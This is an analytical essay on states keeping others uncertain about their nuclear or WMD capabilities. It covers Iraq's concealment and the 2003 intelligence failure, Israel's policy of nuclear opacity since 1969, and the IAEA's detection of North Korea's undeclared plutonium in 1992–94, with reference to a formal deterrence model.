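The most direct evidence comes from research for the US military by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who used captured records and interviews with captured officials. They published some of their findings in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. They reported that, as al-Majid remembered it, Saddam told the Revolutionary Command Council, the regime's highest formal body, that Iraq had no such weapons but should not remove all doubt, because doing so might encourage Israel to attack. This evidence of deterrence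 by doubt depends on one prisoner's memory and concerns deterring Israel.

Records made at the time give less support to the theory that Saddam deliberately maintained doubt about his weapons as a deterrent. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports "no new evidence" for it. In the 1990s meetings it quotes, Saddam and his advisers talk about sanctions, the inspectors, American intentions and the chance of help from France and Russia. Shortly before the break with the inspectors in 1998, he told his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw," because he feared that even they might think he still had hidden weapons.

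The recordings can't settle the matter because Saddam gave his most sensitive instructions orally. He did leave one public clue, a speech in June 2000 arguing that Iraq could not give up its strategic weapons capability if its neighbours kept theirs. He later told an interrogator that he had meant the speech to influence both Iran and the UN.

It is also unclear how urgently Saddam needed to deter Iran. Between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger but thought the immediate risk was low. The army's chief of staff expected to detect any large mobilisation in time. Doubt about Iraq's weapons did not stop every Iranian attack. In April 2001 Iran fired more than 60 missiles at a base of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group that Saddam sheltered. Iran may have held back from a larger attack because it feared chemical weapons, but Iraqi testimony shows only what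 Saddam hoped Iran believed.

### Other reasons to hide the past

Iraq had lied to the UN from the start, which gave it reasons for secrecy unrelated to Iran. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that new admissions made sanctions relief unlikely, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place.

In a recording from May 1995, Iraq's leaders discussed how much to admit about their past biological programme. Tariq Aziz, the foreign-policy chief, wanted to acknowledge the programme so that France and Russia could argue Iraq's case at the Security Council. Kamil warned against admitting that Iraq had put the agents into weapons, and wanted specialists to find another way to account for 17 tons of biological material. The July declaration matched Kamil's advice.

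According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Iraq admitted what it thought its opponents already knew and hid the rest, because it expected new revelations to bring more punishment. This expectation grew stronger. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He later told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He had reason to think so. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. The American threat therefore lacked the reassurance that Fuhrmann considers essential.

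Saddam's fear for his own life explains much of the obstruction between 1996 and 1998. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard had hidden weapons material in the early 1990s, and they also protected him. Inspectors investigating the old concealment therefore wanted access to the same buildings, guards and communications that an assassin or coup plotter would study. Saddam said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, for fear that the Americans would locate him. When inspectors tried to enter a Ba'th Party headquarters in late 1998, he had them turned away because he believed they could pinpoint his position for American bombers. A former official who described the order said there was nothing to hide there. Saddam's suspicion of spying had some basis, since American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had collected intelligence through UNSCOM.

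In one of the worst disputes of 1998, inspectors at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document in July recording how many chemical weapons Iraq had used in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials snatched it back. Husam Amin, who ran Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, later explained that the leadership feared Iran would use such records to claim compensation. Officials withheld the document until 2003 at least partly to protect Iraq from lawsuits, but their refusal to hand it over looked like evidence of a hidden arsenal.

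Saddam also had trouble getting his subordinates to cooperate with inspectors once he wanted them to. Braut-Hegghammer describes disputes inside the Iraqi state over what to disclose and what to deny. In December 2002 Saddam told senior officers to open everything to the inspectors, including battle plans if they asked. Factory managers kept blocking visits because they thought he wanted them to. Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan had to talk for three hours to arms-industry staff who suspected the new policy was not real and feared punishment for following it. Ramadan sometimes could not find Saddam for days, and he eventually approved UN surveillance flights on his own authority. The arms minister told managers to hide papers about illegal purchases of conventional weapons. Inspectors could see that Iraqis were hiding something but could not easily tell what.

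| What happened | How well a bluff aimed at Iran explains it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq destroyed weapons without records, July 1991 | Partly: this left lasting doubt, but Saddam later called it a mistake | Iraq wanted to hide the extent of its past programmes |
| Iraq declared only what inspectors already knew, 1991–95 | Poorly: it denied programmes that would have made it look stronger | It feared that admissions would bring more punishment |
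| Iraq released hidden documents, August 1995 | Poorly | Kamil could reveal the secrets anyway |
| Iraq obstructed visits to palaces and security offices, 1996–98 | Partly: Saddam wanted to hide weaknesses | He feared assassination, air strikes and coups |
| Saddam kept inspectors out, 1998–2002 | Well: he named Iran as the major factor | He expected sanctions to continue whatever he did |
| Saddam readmitted inspectors, November 2002 | Poorly: he gave up much of the doubt | He feared an American invasion |
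| Managers blocked visits, 2002–03 | Poorly: he had ordered cooperation | They feared him and followed old habits |

The theory that Saddam was bluffing is most convincing for the years without inspectors, though even then he had a second good reason to keep them out. For the earlier years, the recordings much more directly support fear of punishment as his motive. He probably came to value doubt about his weapons that he had first created for other reasons.

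### How missing records became confident estimates

Inspectors estimated how much of each weapon or material Iraq had made or bought, subtracted what they could confirm it had used or destroyed, and listed the rest as unaccounted for. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 left large gaps in these accounts, and new evidence could widen them. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the new UN inspection body, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document showed Iraq had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, whereas Iraq had declared 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February Blix cautioned against concluding that the agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

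In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the government and Congress. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes but admitted that they had "little specific information" about it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement because it did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme.

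The analysts were confident partly because of Iraq's record. Iraq's disclosures in 1995 had revealed biological warheads and bombs that the UN had not suspected. *Sanctions with Inspectors* quotes a later CIA review, which found that this had "strengthened the West's perception of Iraq as a successful and efficient deceiver". The disclosures therefore made Iraq's later denials harder to believe. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the same episode as evidence that defectors often revealed more than inspectors. Anyone who accepted his argument had little reason to be reassured when inspectors found nothing.

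Iraq's efforts to erase any trace of its old weapons programmes before inspectors could find it also looked suspicious. Woods, Lacey and Murray described a 2002 message in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Secretary of State Colin Powell played an intercept of such an order to the Security Council in February 2003 as proof of concealment. Iraq had also been moving air-defence equipment around the country to protect it from cruise missiles, and Aziz said the committee handling the inspections never thought these movements would arouse suspicion.

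The official inquiries criticised the reasoning as well as the result. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. A presidential commission concluded in March 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no active programmes, when they should have looked for proof that it did. Missing records are especially damaging under that standard because they leave a state unable to supply the proof.

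Britain made similar mistakes. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence in July 2004 found that analysts had overreacted to past errors, such as missing the scale of Iraq's nuclear work before 1991, and that this risked worst-case estimates losing their caveats and becoming accepted wisdom. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that neither Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee nor its policymakers had examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons, and that the government had presented its judgements to the public with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

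Along with missing records, fabrication and exaggeration contributed to the mistaken belief that Iraq still had these weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Officials also used intelligence politically before the analysis was done. The National Security Archive, which published Battle's collection, reported that officials had drafted a public white paper on Iraq's weapons before anyone requested the estimate. Better records would have left fewer gaps for analysts to fill, but would not have stopped a defector from lying or officials from exaggerating.

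### A message for Tehran that Washington also read

Saddam could not limit the doubt about Iraq's weapons to Iran. The same suspicion that could make Iran less willing to attack could make the United States, which was able to destroy his government, more willing.

Washington's view of Iraq changed sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) recounts that senior American officials claimed Saddam had both weapons of mass destruction and ties to groups such as al-Qaeda. Together, these claims suggested that leaving Iraq alone might be more dangerous than invading it. Saddam made this easier to believe by refusing to offer official condolences, against the advice of most of his ministers, and Iraqi state media praised the attackers.

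Saddam regarded a full American invasion as the worst threat to his rule but wrongly thought it very unlikely. After the four days of bombing in December 1998, he assumed that Western governments would do nothing worse to him. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States already had what it wanted in the region and would avoid a ground war for fear of casualties. If he had been right, keeping Iran in doubt about his weapons would have led to little beyond more sanctions and occasional air strikes.

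Some people in Baghdad also believed that Iraq might have secret weapons. Saddam had told his generals to leave the rest to him because he had "something in his hand", and many took this to mean a secret weapon. Morale fell quickly in December 2002 when he told them that there was none. American certainty also made some Iraqi officials wonder whether such weapons existed. The minister in charge of the arms industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, knew of none, but he could not see why President Bush would threaten war without irrefutable information. In late March 2003, Saddam confused matters again by asking his ministers to resist for a week, after which he would take over. He seems to have had an insurgency in mind.

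In theory, Saddam could have privately assured the United States that Iraq no longer had the weapons while leaving Iran uncertain. Senior Iraqis did approach UNSCOM's leaders several times between 1994 and 1998 to seek talks with the United States, and they offered to make Iraq Washington's "best friend in the region". The CIA said such approaches failed because Iraq apparently wanted to keep both Saddam's government and the option of rebuilding the weapons. A private assurance would also have needed proof, and Iraq had little to offer. Inspectors could have supplied it, but they would have reported to the Security Council, where Iran could learn the result.

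Iraq could not end the doubt about its weapons simply by admitting inspectors, although a state can do so in Baliga and Sjöström's game. It admitted them in 2002, but their failure to find weapons did not persuade the US government, which expected Iraq to hide them well.

### Whether disclosure would have prevented the war

Some American leaders wanted Saddam gone whatever he disclosed. In March 2002 Bush told a group of senators, "we're taking him out". That July Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the diplomat Richard Haass that the president had already made up his mind about Iraq. In March 2003 Washington publicly gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, while Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Other evidence suggests that the policy was less settled. In February 2002 Bush had suggested that the threat of overthrow might make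 Saddam change, and in January 2003 he was still telling Rice that they would "probably" have to go to war.

*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars into two schools on the motive for the invasion. The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove the combined threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorism. The hegemony school holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading liberal democracy. A post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva argues that Washington invaded mainly for security, to stop a suspected nuclear programme that it expected to shift the balance of power quickly. If that is right, convincing proof of disarmament would have removed the main reason for war, but if the hegemony school is right, it would have removed only the main public justification.

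The last weeks before the invasion suggest that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was not the only motive. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began 13 days later. Supporters of the security explanation can reply that Washington distrusted the inspectors because they had missed the programme before 1991. If so, more cooperation from Iraq in 2003 would probably not have prevented the invasion either.

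Disclosure would have been much more likely to work in 1991 than later. Inspectors could have counted the weapons before destroying them, which would have prevented most of the gaps that analysts later filled with estimates. It might not have ended sanctions, given Washington's hostility to Saddam, and it would have exposed weaknesses that he thought Iran could exploit. It might not have prevented a war after September 2001 either, but leaders who wanted one would have had to justify it on other grounds. That would have been especially hard in Britain, where Tony Blair's government based its case on the weapons.

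By late 2002 Iraq could not fully document its disarmament, because it had destroyed the evidence in 1991. Saddam's government let inspectors into its palaces, destroyed missiles that exceeded the permitted range and made commanders sign statements that their units had no banned weapons. Even before the invasion, Iraqi officials had come to think that cooperation was pointless. When Blix and ElBaradei urged them over dinner in Baghdad in February 2003 to be more forthcoming, one of the officials, Amin, answered, "Whatever we do, it is a done deal." Iranian writers now cite Iraq as a warning.

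## Israel: an arsenal widely believed in but never acknowledged

Unlike Iraq in 2003, Israel has the weapons that other countries suspect it of having, but no Israeli government has officially acknowledged them. Israel adopted this policy of opacity so that it could build a bomb without a confrontation with the United States, rather than in response to an attack on its nuclear programme. Its experience is therefore only indirect evidence about what a state gains by turning to ambiguity after a strike.

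### Hiding Dimona

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the nuclear project in the second half of the 1950s. *Israel* (Cohen, 2008) traces the decision to the Holocaust and to Ben-Gurion's fear that a coalition of Arab armies might overwhelm a small country without a great-power ally. A secret agreement with France in 1957 led to a reactor complex near the desert town of Dimona. Israel built a six-storey plant under the complex to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and very few people in either government knew about it.

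American diplomats saw the construction site at Dimona from a helicopter in early 1960, and their Israeli escort told them it was a "textile factory", according to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026). By December, US intelligence had recognised it as a reactor, and Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was for research. One of his aides later called the secrecy a "stupid mistake", according to an embassy telegram published in Cohen and Burr's *Israeli Cover Stories about the Dimona Reactor Dismayed Top Level Officials* (2015).

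President John F. Kennedy wanted proof that the Dimona reactor was peaceful. In 1963 he warned Israel's leaders that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about it, as letters published by the National Security Archive show. He asked for two full-access visits a year, and Ben-Gurion offered one.

American scientists inspected Dimona eight times between 1961 and 1969. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes how the staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They disguised parts of the site and presented it as a training centre for a future nuclear power industry. They also walled off the lift to the underground plant, according to a documentary that CNN cites. In 1965 Dimona's director said the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel never returned any and went on to extract plutonium from it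 every six months.

The visitors' 1966 report allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit. In March 1967 a State Department memorandum passed on claims from sources in Tel Aviv that Dimona had a separation plant and that Israel could assemble a weapon within six to eight weeks. The next team visited in April and reported flatly that no such plant existed. About a month later, just before the Six-Day War, Israel secretly assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

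In Baliga and Sjöström's game, inspectors always find out whether a state is armed, but the restricted visits to Dimona falsely reassured Washington, which was worse for it than no visits. The scientists on the last visit, in 1969, complained that their government would not support a real inspection in which they could ask direct questions.

A bomb kept this secret could not deter anyone, and Israeli planners recognized the problem in 1967. In *Israel's NC3 Profile*, Cohen (2019) describes a contingency plan, codenamed Shimshon, to fly a nuclear device by helicopter to an empty part of the Sinai desert and explode it as a demonstration if the country's survival was at stake. He doubts that Israel's leaders seriously considered the plan.

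### The 1969 understanding

From the mid-1960s, Israel promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol banned a full nuclear test to keep the promise credible but let development continue.

In November 1968, while negotiating the sale of American Phantom jets, Israel and the United States argued over the meaning of Israel's promise not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington, said introducing a weapon meant testing it or officially acknowledging it. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, said it meant possessing all the physical components. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build an arsenal without breaking its promise. Each government kept its own interpretation, and the sale went ahead.

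Richard Nixon became president two months later. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) contains records of the secret debate that followed. Senior officials wanted Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have barred it from having nuclear weapons, and some proposed withholding the Phantoms if it refused. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to apply pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, supported some of the officials' ideas but thought secrecy might be enough. He wrote in a draft memorandum to Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

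Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage, and on 26 September 1969 he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone. Historians have found no record of the conversation in either country's national archives. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), later documents suggest that Meir promised "no test, no declaration, no visibility" and that the White House then stopped pressing Israel. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty.

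Washington also ended the visits to Dimona. The understanding was so secret that in June 1970 a State Department official was still trying to arrange the next visit. By 1975 the department was being deliberately ambiguous too. It refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although US intelligence was convinced of it.

### Opacity in practice

After 1969, Israel had to turn a vague promise into rules for storing and handling weapons. A committee of senior officials decided to keep them unassembled. Civilians from the nuclear agency held the fissile cores, while the armed forces held the aircraft and missiles that would deliver the weapons. Cohen points out that, strictly speaking, Israel then had no nuclear weapons, only the capability to have them. The separation also meant that a nuclear attack would take hours to prepare. Cohen does not know whether the rule still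 holds, particularly for submarines, which cannot easily collect warheads from a depot in a crisis.

Israel has never openly tested a nuclear weapon, though some people suspect it was responsible for a possible nuclear explosion off South Africa in 1979. Its military censors require journalists to attribute any reference to the arsenal to "foreign sources", so Israelis can read detailed estimates of their country's weapons as long as the estimates come from abroad.

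Leaks have not ended the policy. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave the *Sunday Times* evidence of a large and advanced programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Outside estimates of the arsenal rose to between 100 and 200 warheads, but among Western governments only Norway's made a political issue of the disclosure, because Norway had supplied Dimona with heavy water. The official Arab response was also muted. The policy continued even after Prime Minister Ehud Olmert in effect confirmed the arsenal in public in 2006.

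American officials have kept to the understanding. Jimmy Carter and Colin Powell acknowledged the arsenal only after leaving office. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a congressional hearing, "I think most of the world assesses that they do," which CNN called perhaps the frankest public assessment by any US diplomat.

Israel may also remind others of the arsenal by letting the press report on it. In November 2026 several Israeli outlets reported an estimate by Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists that the country has about 90 warheads. *Israel Boasts of Dozens of Nuclear Warheads*, a Russian-language article in IsraelInfo, noted that the reports appeared at the same time and with the censor's permission, and inferred that somebody wanted them published. The inference is speculative, since censors routinely clear foreign estimates.

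### Why this is not a bluff

Opacity leaves rivals unsure about the size and design of Israel's arsenal but not about its existence. In *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review of Cohen's 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, Ramberg writes that outside estimates have ranged over the years from 60 warheads to more than 400. An attacker deterred by 90 warheads would hardly be bolder if it expected only 60.

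Under the attack rule in Baliga and Sjöström's model, Israel gives up little deterrence by staying silent. If a rival already puts the chance that the weapon exists at 95%, an official announcement would raise the threshold only from 6.27 to 6.6, using the earlier example's figures for a state that is probably not reckless. Saddam feared that an inspection would expose him as weak, but Israel runs no such risk.

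Deterrence also depends on what an attacker could destroy. Ben-Gurion's critics warned in the early 1960s that a nuclear programme might provoke the Arab states into a preventive war, and a programme concentrated at Dimona would have been an obvious target. By the time outsiders were confident that Israel had a bomb, a strike on the reactor could not destroy the weapons already made.

Israel later made the arsenal harder to destroy by buying German submarines. Its military chief of staff vetoed the plan in 1990 because of the cost, but Israel reversed the decision after Iraqi missiles hit its cities in the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than Western intelligence had detected. Germany paid for the first two boats and half of the third, and all three had arrived by July 2000. Israel now has six submarines, according to The National's *Ageing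 reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026).

Outsiders widely assume that some of the submarines carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles. ynet's *A New Round Structure at Dimona* (2026), a Hebrew summary of the November estimate, reports that the unusual diameter of the tubes may suit such a missile. No one outside Israel has confirmed this. But a rival considering a first strike would have to find every submarine at sea, and could lose several cities if it missed one.

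### What the arsenal has and has not deterred

Belief in the arsenal deters a rival only from attacks that it thinks Israel might answer with nuclear weapons. In the mid-to-late 1960s, Israeli strategists identified four events that might justify nuclear use:

- an Arab army breaking through into populated areas inside Israel's post-1949 borders;
- the destruction of the Israeli air force;
- devastating air attacks on Israeli cities, or chemical or biological attacks on them;
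- a nuclear attack on Israeli territory.

Even these were hard to plan for. Bombing an invading army before it crossed the border would be politically unacceptable, and bombing it afterwards would endanger Israeli troops and civilians. The strategists also saw that a government that had never admitted to having the bomb would struggle to threaten anyone with it, so they concluded that Israel would have to demonstrate the weapon first. Cohen thinks Israel's later wars made it almost inconceivable that the country would use nuclear weapons in response to anything short of a nuclear attack. He therefore considers the deterrent credible only against threats to the state's existence.

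The October 1973 war shows that the arsenal does not deter every large attack. Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise when Israel's nuclear capability was already widely assumed. Within a day they had taken the east bank of the Suez Canal and much of the Golan Heights. Israel had occupied both in 1967, so the assault did not cross the first of the four lines. Fear of the bomb may have limited the attackers' aims, at least Egypt's. But the Egyptian army also had a conventional reason to stay near the canal, because its air-defence missiles gave it little protection farther east.

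On 7 October the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for Israel's survival and asked to prepare for a possible nuclear demonstration. Meir refused. Ramberg reports the view, held by Cohen and others, that an alert of Israel's nuclear-capable missiles frightened Washington into airlifting conventional arms. A later study that Cohen co-wrote found that Israel's first steps were precautions, not signals. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States could have reacted to an alert that Israel had not meant it to see. If it did, the arsenal's influence on an ally is clearer than its influence on the attackers.

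In 1991 Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical weapons. Israel failed to deter the missile attacks, but Cohen counts the absence of a chemical attack as a success for its nuclear posture. Other explanations fit equally well. The United States had warned Iraq not to use chemical weapons, and Saddam had a reason to hold back his remaining arsenal because he thought it was keeping the coalition away from Baghdad.

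Iran attacked Israel directly with missiles and drones in April 2024 and with ballistic missiles in October 2024. It fired many more during the wars of 2025 and 2026, which began with strikes on Iran. One Iranian missile damaged a kindergarten in the town of Dimona. Iran's leaders evidently judged, correctly, that Israel would not answer conventional missiles with nuclear weapons. Much of this fire was retaliation, which is harder to deter than an unprovoked attack because a government that has just been struck may see restraint as more dangerous than responding.

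We can learn little from these exchanges about attacks that threaten Israel's survival. Berenji (2025) notes in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* that few Iranian missiles and drones got through Israel's defences in 2024 and 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. It could not have destroyed Israel even if it had been willing to accept the consequences, so its restraint, if it was restraint, does not show that the arsenal deterred it.

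Cohen credits the arsenal with a slower effect on Arab governments. He notes that 1973 was the last great war between Israel and Arab armies, and that talk of destroying Israel declined afterward. He adds that remarks by Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, on his 1977 visit to Jerusalem implied that the bomb had helped persuade Egypt to accept Israel as permanent. This is plausible, but Egypt also recovered the Sinai and gained American aid by making peace, and Israel had repeatedly beaten Arab armies with conventional weapons. The arsenal has not deterred attacks in general. The record is consistent with its deterring attempts to destroy the state, but offers no clear test of this.

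### How much depends on the United States

American protection may explain much of the success of Israel's nuclear opacity. Before 1969, the United States was the government best placed to make Israel choose between its nuclear programme and its security. Kennedy threatened to force that choice, and Nixon's officials proposed a way to do it. Israel avoided the choice because Nixon decided to tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel kept it hidden.

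The United States then shielded Israel when other countries raised the programme at the United Nations and the IAEA, whose inspectors have never monitored Dimona. Cohen writes that the 1969 deal would have been less successful without this support, which also influenced other Western governments. A state whose chief adversary is the United States could copy Israel's silence but would not get this protection.

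Opacity probably made the protection easier to give, because American presidents could oppose the spread of nuclear weapons without publicly making an exception for Israel. It is much less clear that silence discouraged Israel's neighbours from seeking a bomb. Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear programmes at some point, and Iran came close to a weapon. Ramberg argues that an open Israeli arsenal would have made such efforts faster and more numerous. That may be true, but it can't be tested, because Israel has never acknowledged having an arsenal.

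Political support for the arrangement has weakened in Washington. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel. Some Democratic lawmakers want their government to stop pretending not to know about Israel's bomb. Joaquin Castro, a member of the House intelligence committee, told CNN that the old policy had become "reckless and dangerous". He objects to the United States fighting a war alongside Israel without knowing what would lead Israel to use nuclear weapons.

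### Whether Israel should end opacity

In *The Worst-Kept Secret*, Cohen argues that opacity suited an earlier period but has become outdated, because Israel's nuclear status is no longer in doubt. He objects mainly that opacity prevents democratic control. Parliament does not discuss or review the programme, and the government discloses nothing about who may order a nuclear strike or how it prevents an unauthorised one. Cohen fears that a small group shielded from outside criticism will make serious mistakes. *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity*, a 2016 article by Adam Raz for the Israeli research institute INSS, adds that officials now use the policy to suppress debate that would reveal no nuclear facts.

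Cohen's own history gives this complaint some force. A deterrent that depends on secrecy can leave even the people running it unsure who is in charge. In June 1967, just as Israel was assembling its first devices, Eshkol had to hand the defence ministry to Dayan, and officials wrote a one-page document to settle what each man controlled. In 1973 there were signs that nuclear components had gone to air bases, possibly on the initiative of Dayan or his aide, and historians still cannot establish whether Meir knew.

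Cohen proposes a modest remedy, a law defining the powers of the atomic energy commission and the prime minister, with some parliamentary supervision. He would punish publication only where it was nearly certain to harm the national interest. He thinks Israel could do this without formally ending opacity, and he concedes that the policy has given the country deterrence, freedom to develop its weapons and a tacit American partner.

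Ramberg uses these concessions to argue that if opacity has done Israel so little harm, there is no good reason to risk disclosure. Disclosure would also make it harder for the United States to argue against other countries' nuclear weapons, and it could trigger sanctions or bans on arms sales. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an announcement might increase pressure on other countries in the region to follow. Ramberg's argument is stronger on foreign policy than on democratic control, since Israel could strengthen oversight at home without announcing anything abroad.

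In *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity' to 'Selective Disclosure'*, the political scientist Louis René Beres argues that Israel should reveal more about its nuclear weapons to strengthen deterrence. An enemy must believe that the weapons can survive a first strike and get through the enemy's defences, and that Israel would use them. He thinks a threat can be too destructive to be credible, because nobody expects a government to destroy cities over a limited attack. He therefore wants Israel to disclose enough to show that it has smaller, measured nuclear options, including against enemies without nuclear weapons. The BESA Center (2026) published a similar call for "selective nuclear disclosure", tied to a new law requiring each Israeli government to write a national security strategy within 150 days of taking office.

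Beres is right that a threat of total destruction does not prevent limited war, as Iran's missile attacks showed, and that opacity makes it hard to communicate any smaller threat. But disclosing smaller weapons would not by itself persuade Iran that Israel would respond with the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945 to missiles that its defences mostly stop. If Israel made an explicit threat and did not carry it out, that could also weaken its deterrent against worse attacks. Rivals already assume that the arsenal could survive an attack, so disclosure would have to convince them that Israel is willing to use it, and willingness is much harder to demonstrate than a capability such as submarines.

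A rival's bomb could force Israel to decide whether to acknowledge its arsenal. In 2008 Cohen wrote that, according to conventional wisdom in Israel, an Iranian nuclear test would almost certainly require Israel to test as well. He thought the choice would be less clear if Iran, like Israel, acquired a weapon and never acknowledged it.

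## North Korea: uncertainty on the way to a tested bomb, 1992–2006

North Korea, like Israel, is a contrast case, because nobody had attacked its nuclear programme when it began to keep others uncertain about its capabilities. Israel deceived visiting inspectors for years, whereas inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration within about two months. The North Korean government then stopped them from finding out how much it had hidden.

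### The mismatch of 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. That May it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. According to an IAEA account from 1993, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from fuel used in its small reactor at Yongbyon. It presented the plutonium and the waste for inspectors to sample.

Inspectors can test such a claim because reprocessing leaves chemical evidence. A plant dissolves used fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, but traces of plutonium stay in the liquid waste. Reactor plutonium is a mixture of isotopes whose proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should contain the same mixture. If they differ, the waste came from fuel that the state has not declared. Inspectors can also estimate when the plutonium was separated.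 Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present shows how much time has passed since then. Samples from a single reprocessing campaign should all give the same date.

By July 1992 the IAEA had found that North Korea's plutonium and waste did not match, which suggested that the country had plutonium it had not declared. But a small sample can reveal undeclared plutonium without showing how much there is. The missing plutonium might have weighed a few grams or several kilograms, and a bomb needs about six kilograms.

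WISE's *Accident and metallic plutonium in N.Korea* (1993) reported that two waste stores at Yongbyon were thought to be key to determining how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal when talks with the United States began in June, but still refused access to the stores.

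The other way was to examine the fuel in the reactor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors, Citing Evasion, Leave N. Korea*, some American officials suspected that North Korea had made one or two bombs with plutonium from fuel it replaced in 1989. North Korea said it had removed only a few rods that year. Inspectors could have tested this claim by measuring selected rods, because rods in the reactor since it started in 1986 would show more use than replacements. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors take proper samples. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, warned that the agency might lose its chance to verify whether North Korea had diverted plutonium.

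As in Iraq, this doubt began with a lie that failed, and North Korea probably did not intend it. It wanted the IAEA to believe its false declaration. If the agency had, Washington would have had less reason to suspect a bomb.

### Why the United States did not strike in 1994

In the spring of 1994, the Clinton administration reportedly planned an air attack on Yongbyon in detail. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) says the attack would have entombed the plutonium in the reactor and destroyed the reprocessing plant. The immediate worry was the 8,000 fuel rods North Korea was unloading, which held enough plutonium for about six bombs. *Living with Ambiguity* (Litwak, 2008) reports that William Perry, the defence secretary, considered reprocessing them a red line that could have led to the use of force. Opinions still differ on how close the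 administration came to attacking.

Senior officials assumed that bombing Yongbyon would start a full-scale war. North Korea had massed artillery and rocket launchers near the border, within range of Seoul, and tens of thousands of American troops were stationed in the South. An attacker would have faced this danger whether or not North Korea had a bomb.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the cost of a conventional war reduces *a*, the attacker's gain. In the earlier example, an attacker facing an even chance of a bomb attacked only if its gain exceeded 3.3. Suppose destroying Yongbyon was worth 10 to the United States. If a conventional war would cost 5, the net gain is 5 and the United States attacks despite the doubt. If the war would cost 8, the net gain is 2, so the United States would attack a state it knew was unarmed but not one that might have a bomb. If the war would cost 12, the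 United States holds off even if it is sure there is no bomb. Doubt therefore prevents an attack only when the war would cost between 6.7 and 10. The numbers are invented, but they show why doubt about a bomb can add little deterrence when a state already has a deterrent as strong as the artillery facing Seoul.

The CIA's estimate of a 50-50 chance that North Korea had a hidden bomb may have made some officials more cautious, as Fuhrmann suggests. They still planned for a possible attack, partly because they suspected that North Korea was secretly making plutonium. An air strike might not have destroyed plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden, but it could have stopped the country from making much more, which was Washington's main concern.

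South Korea had reason to object, since a war would be fought largely on its territory. Its president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told Clinton that South Korean troops would not take part. He was describing his own role, and it is unclear whether the American plan got far enough for his opposition to be decisive.

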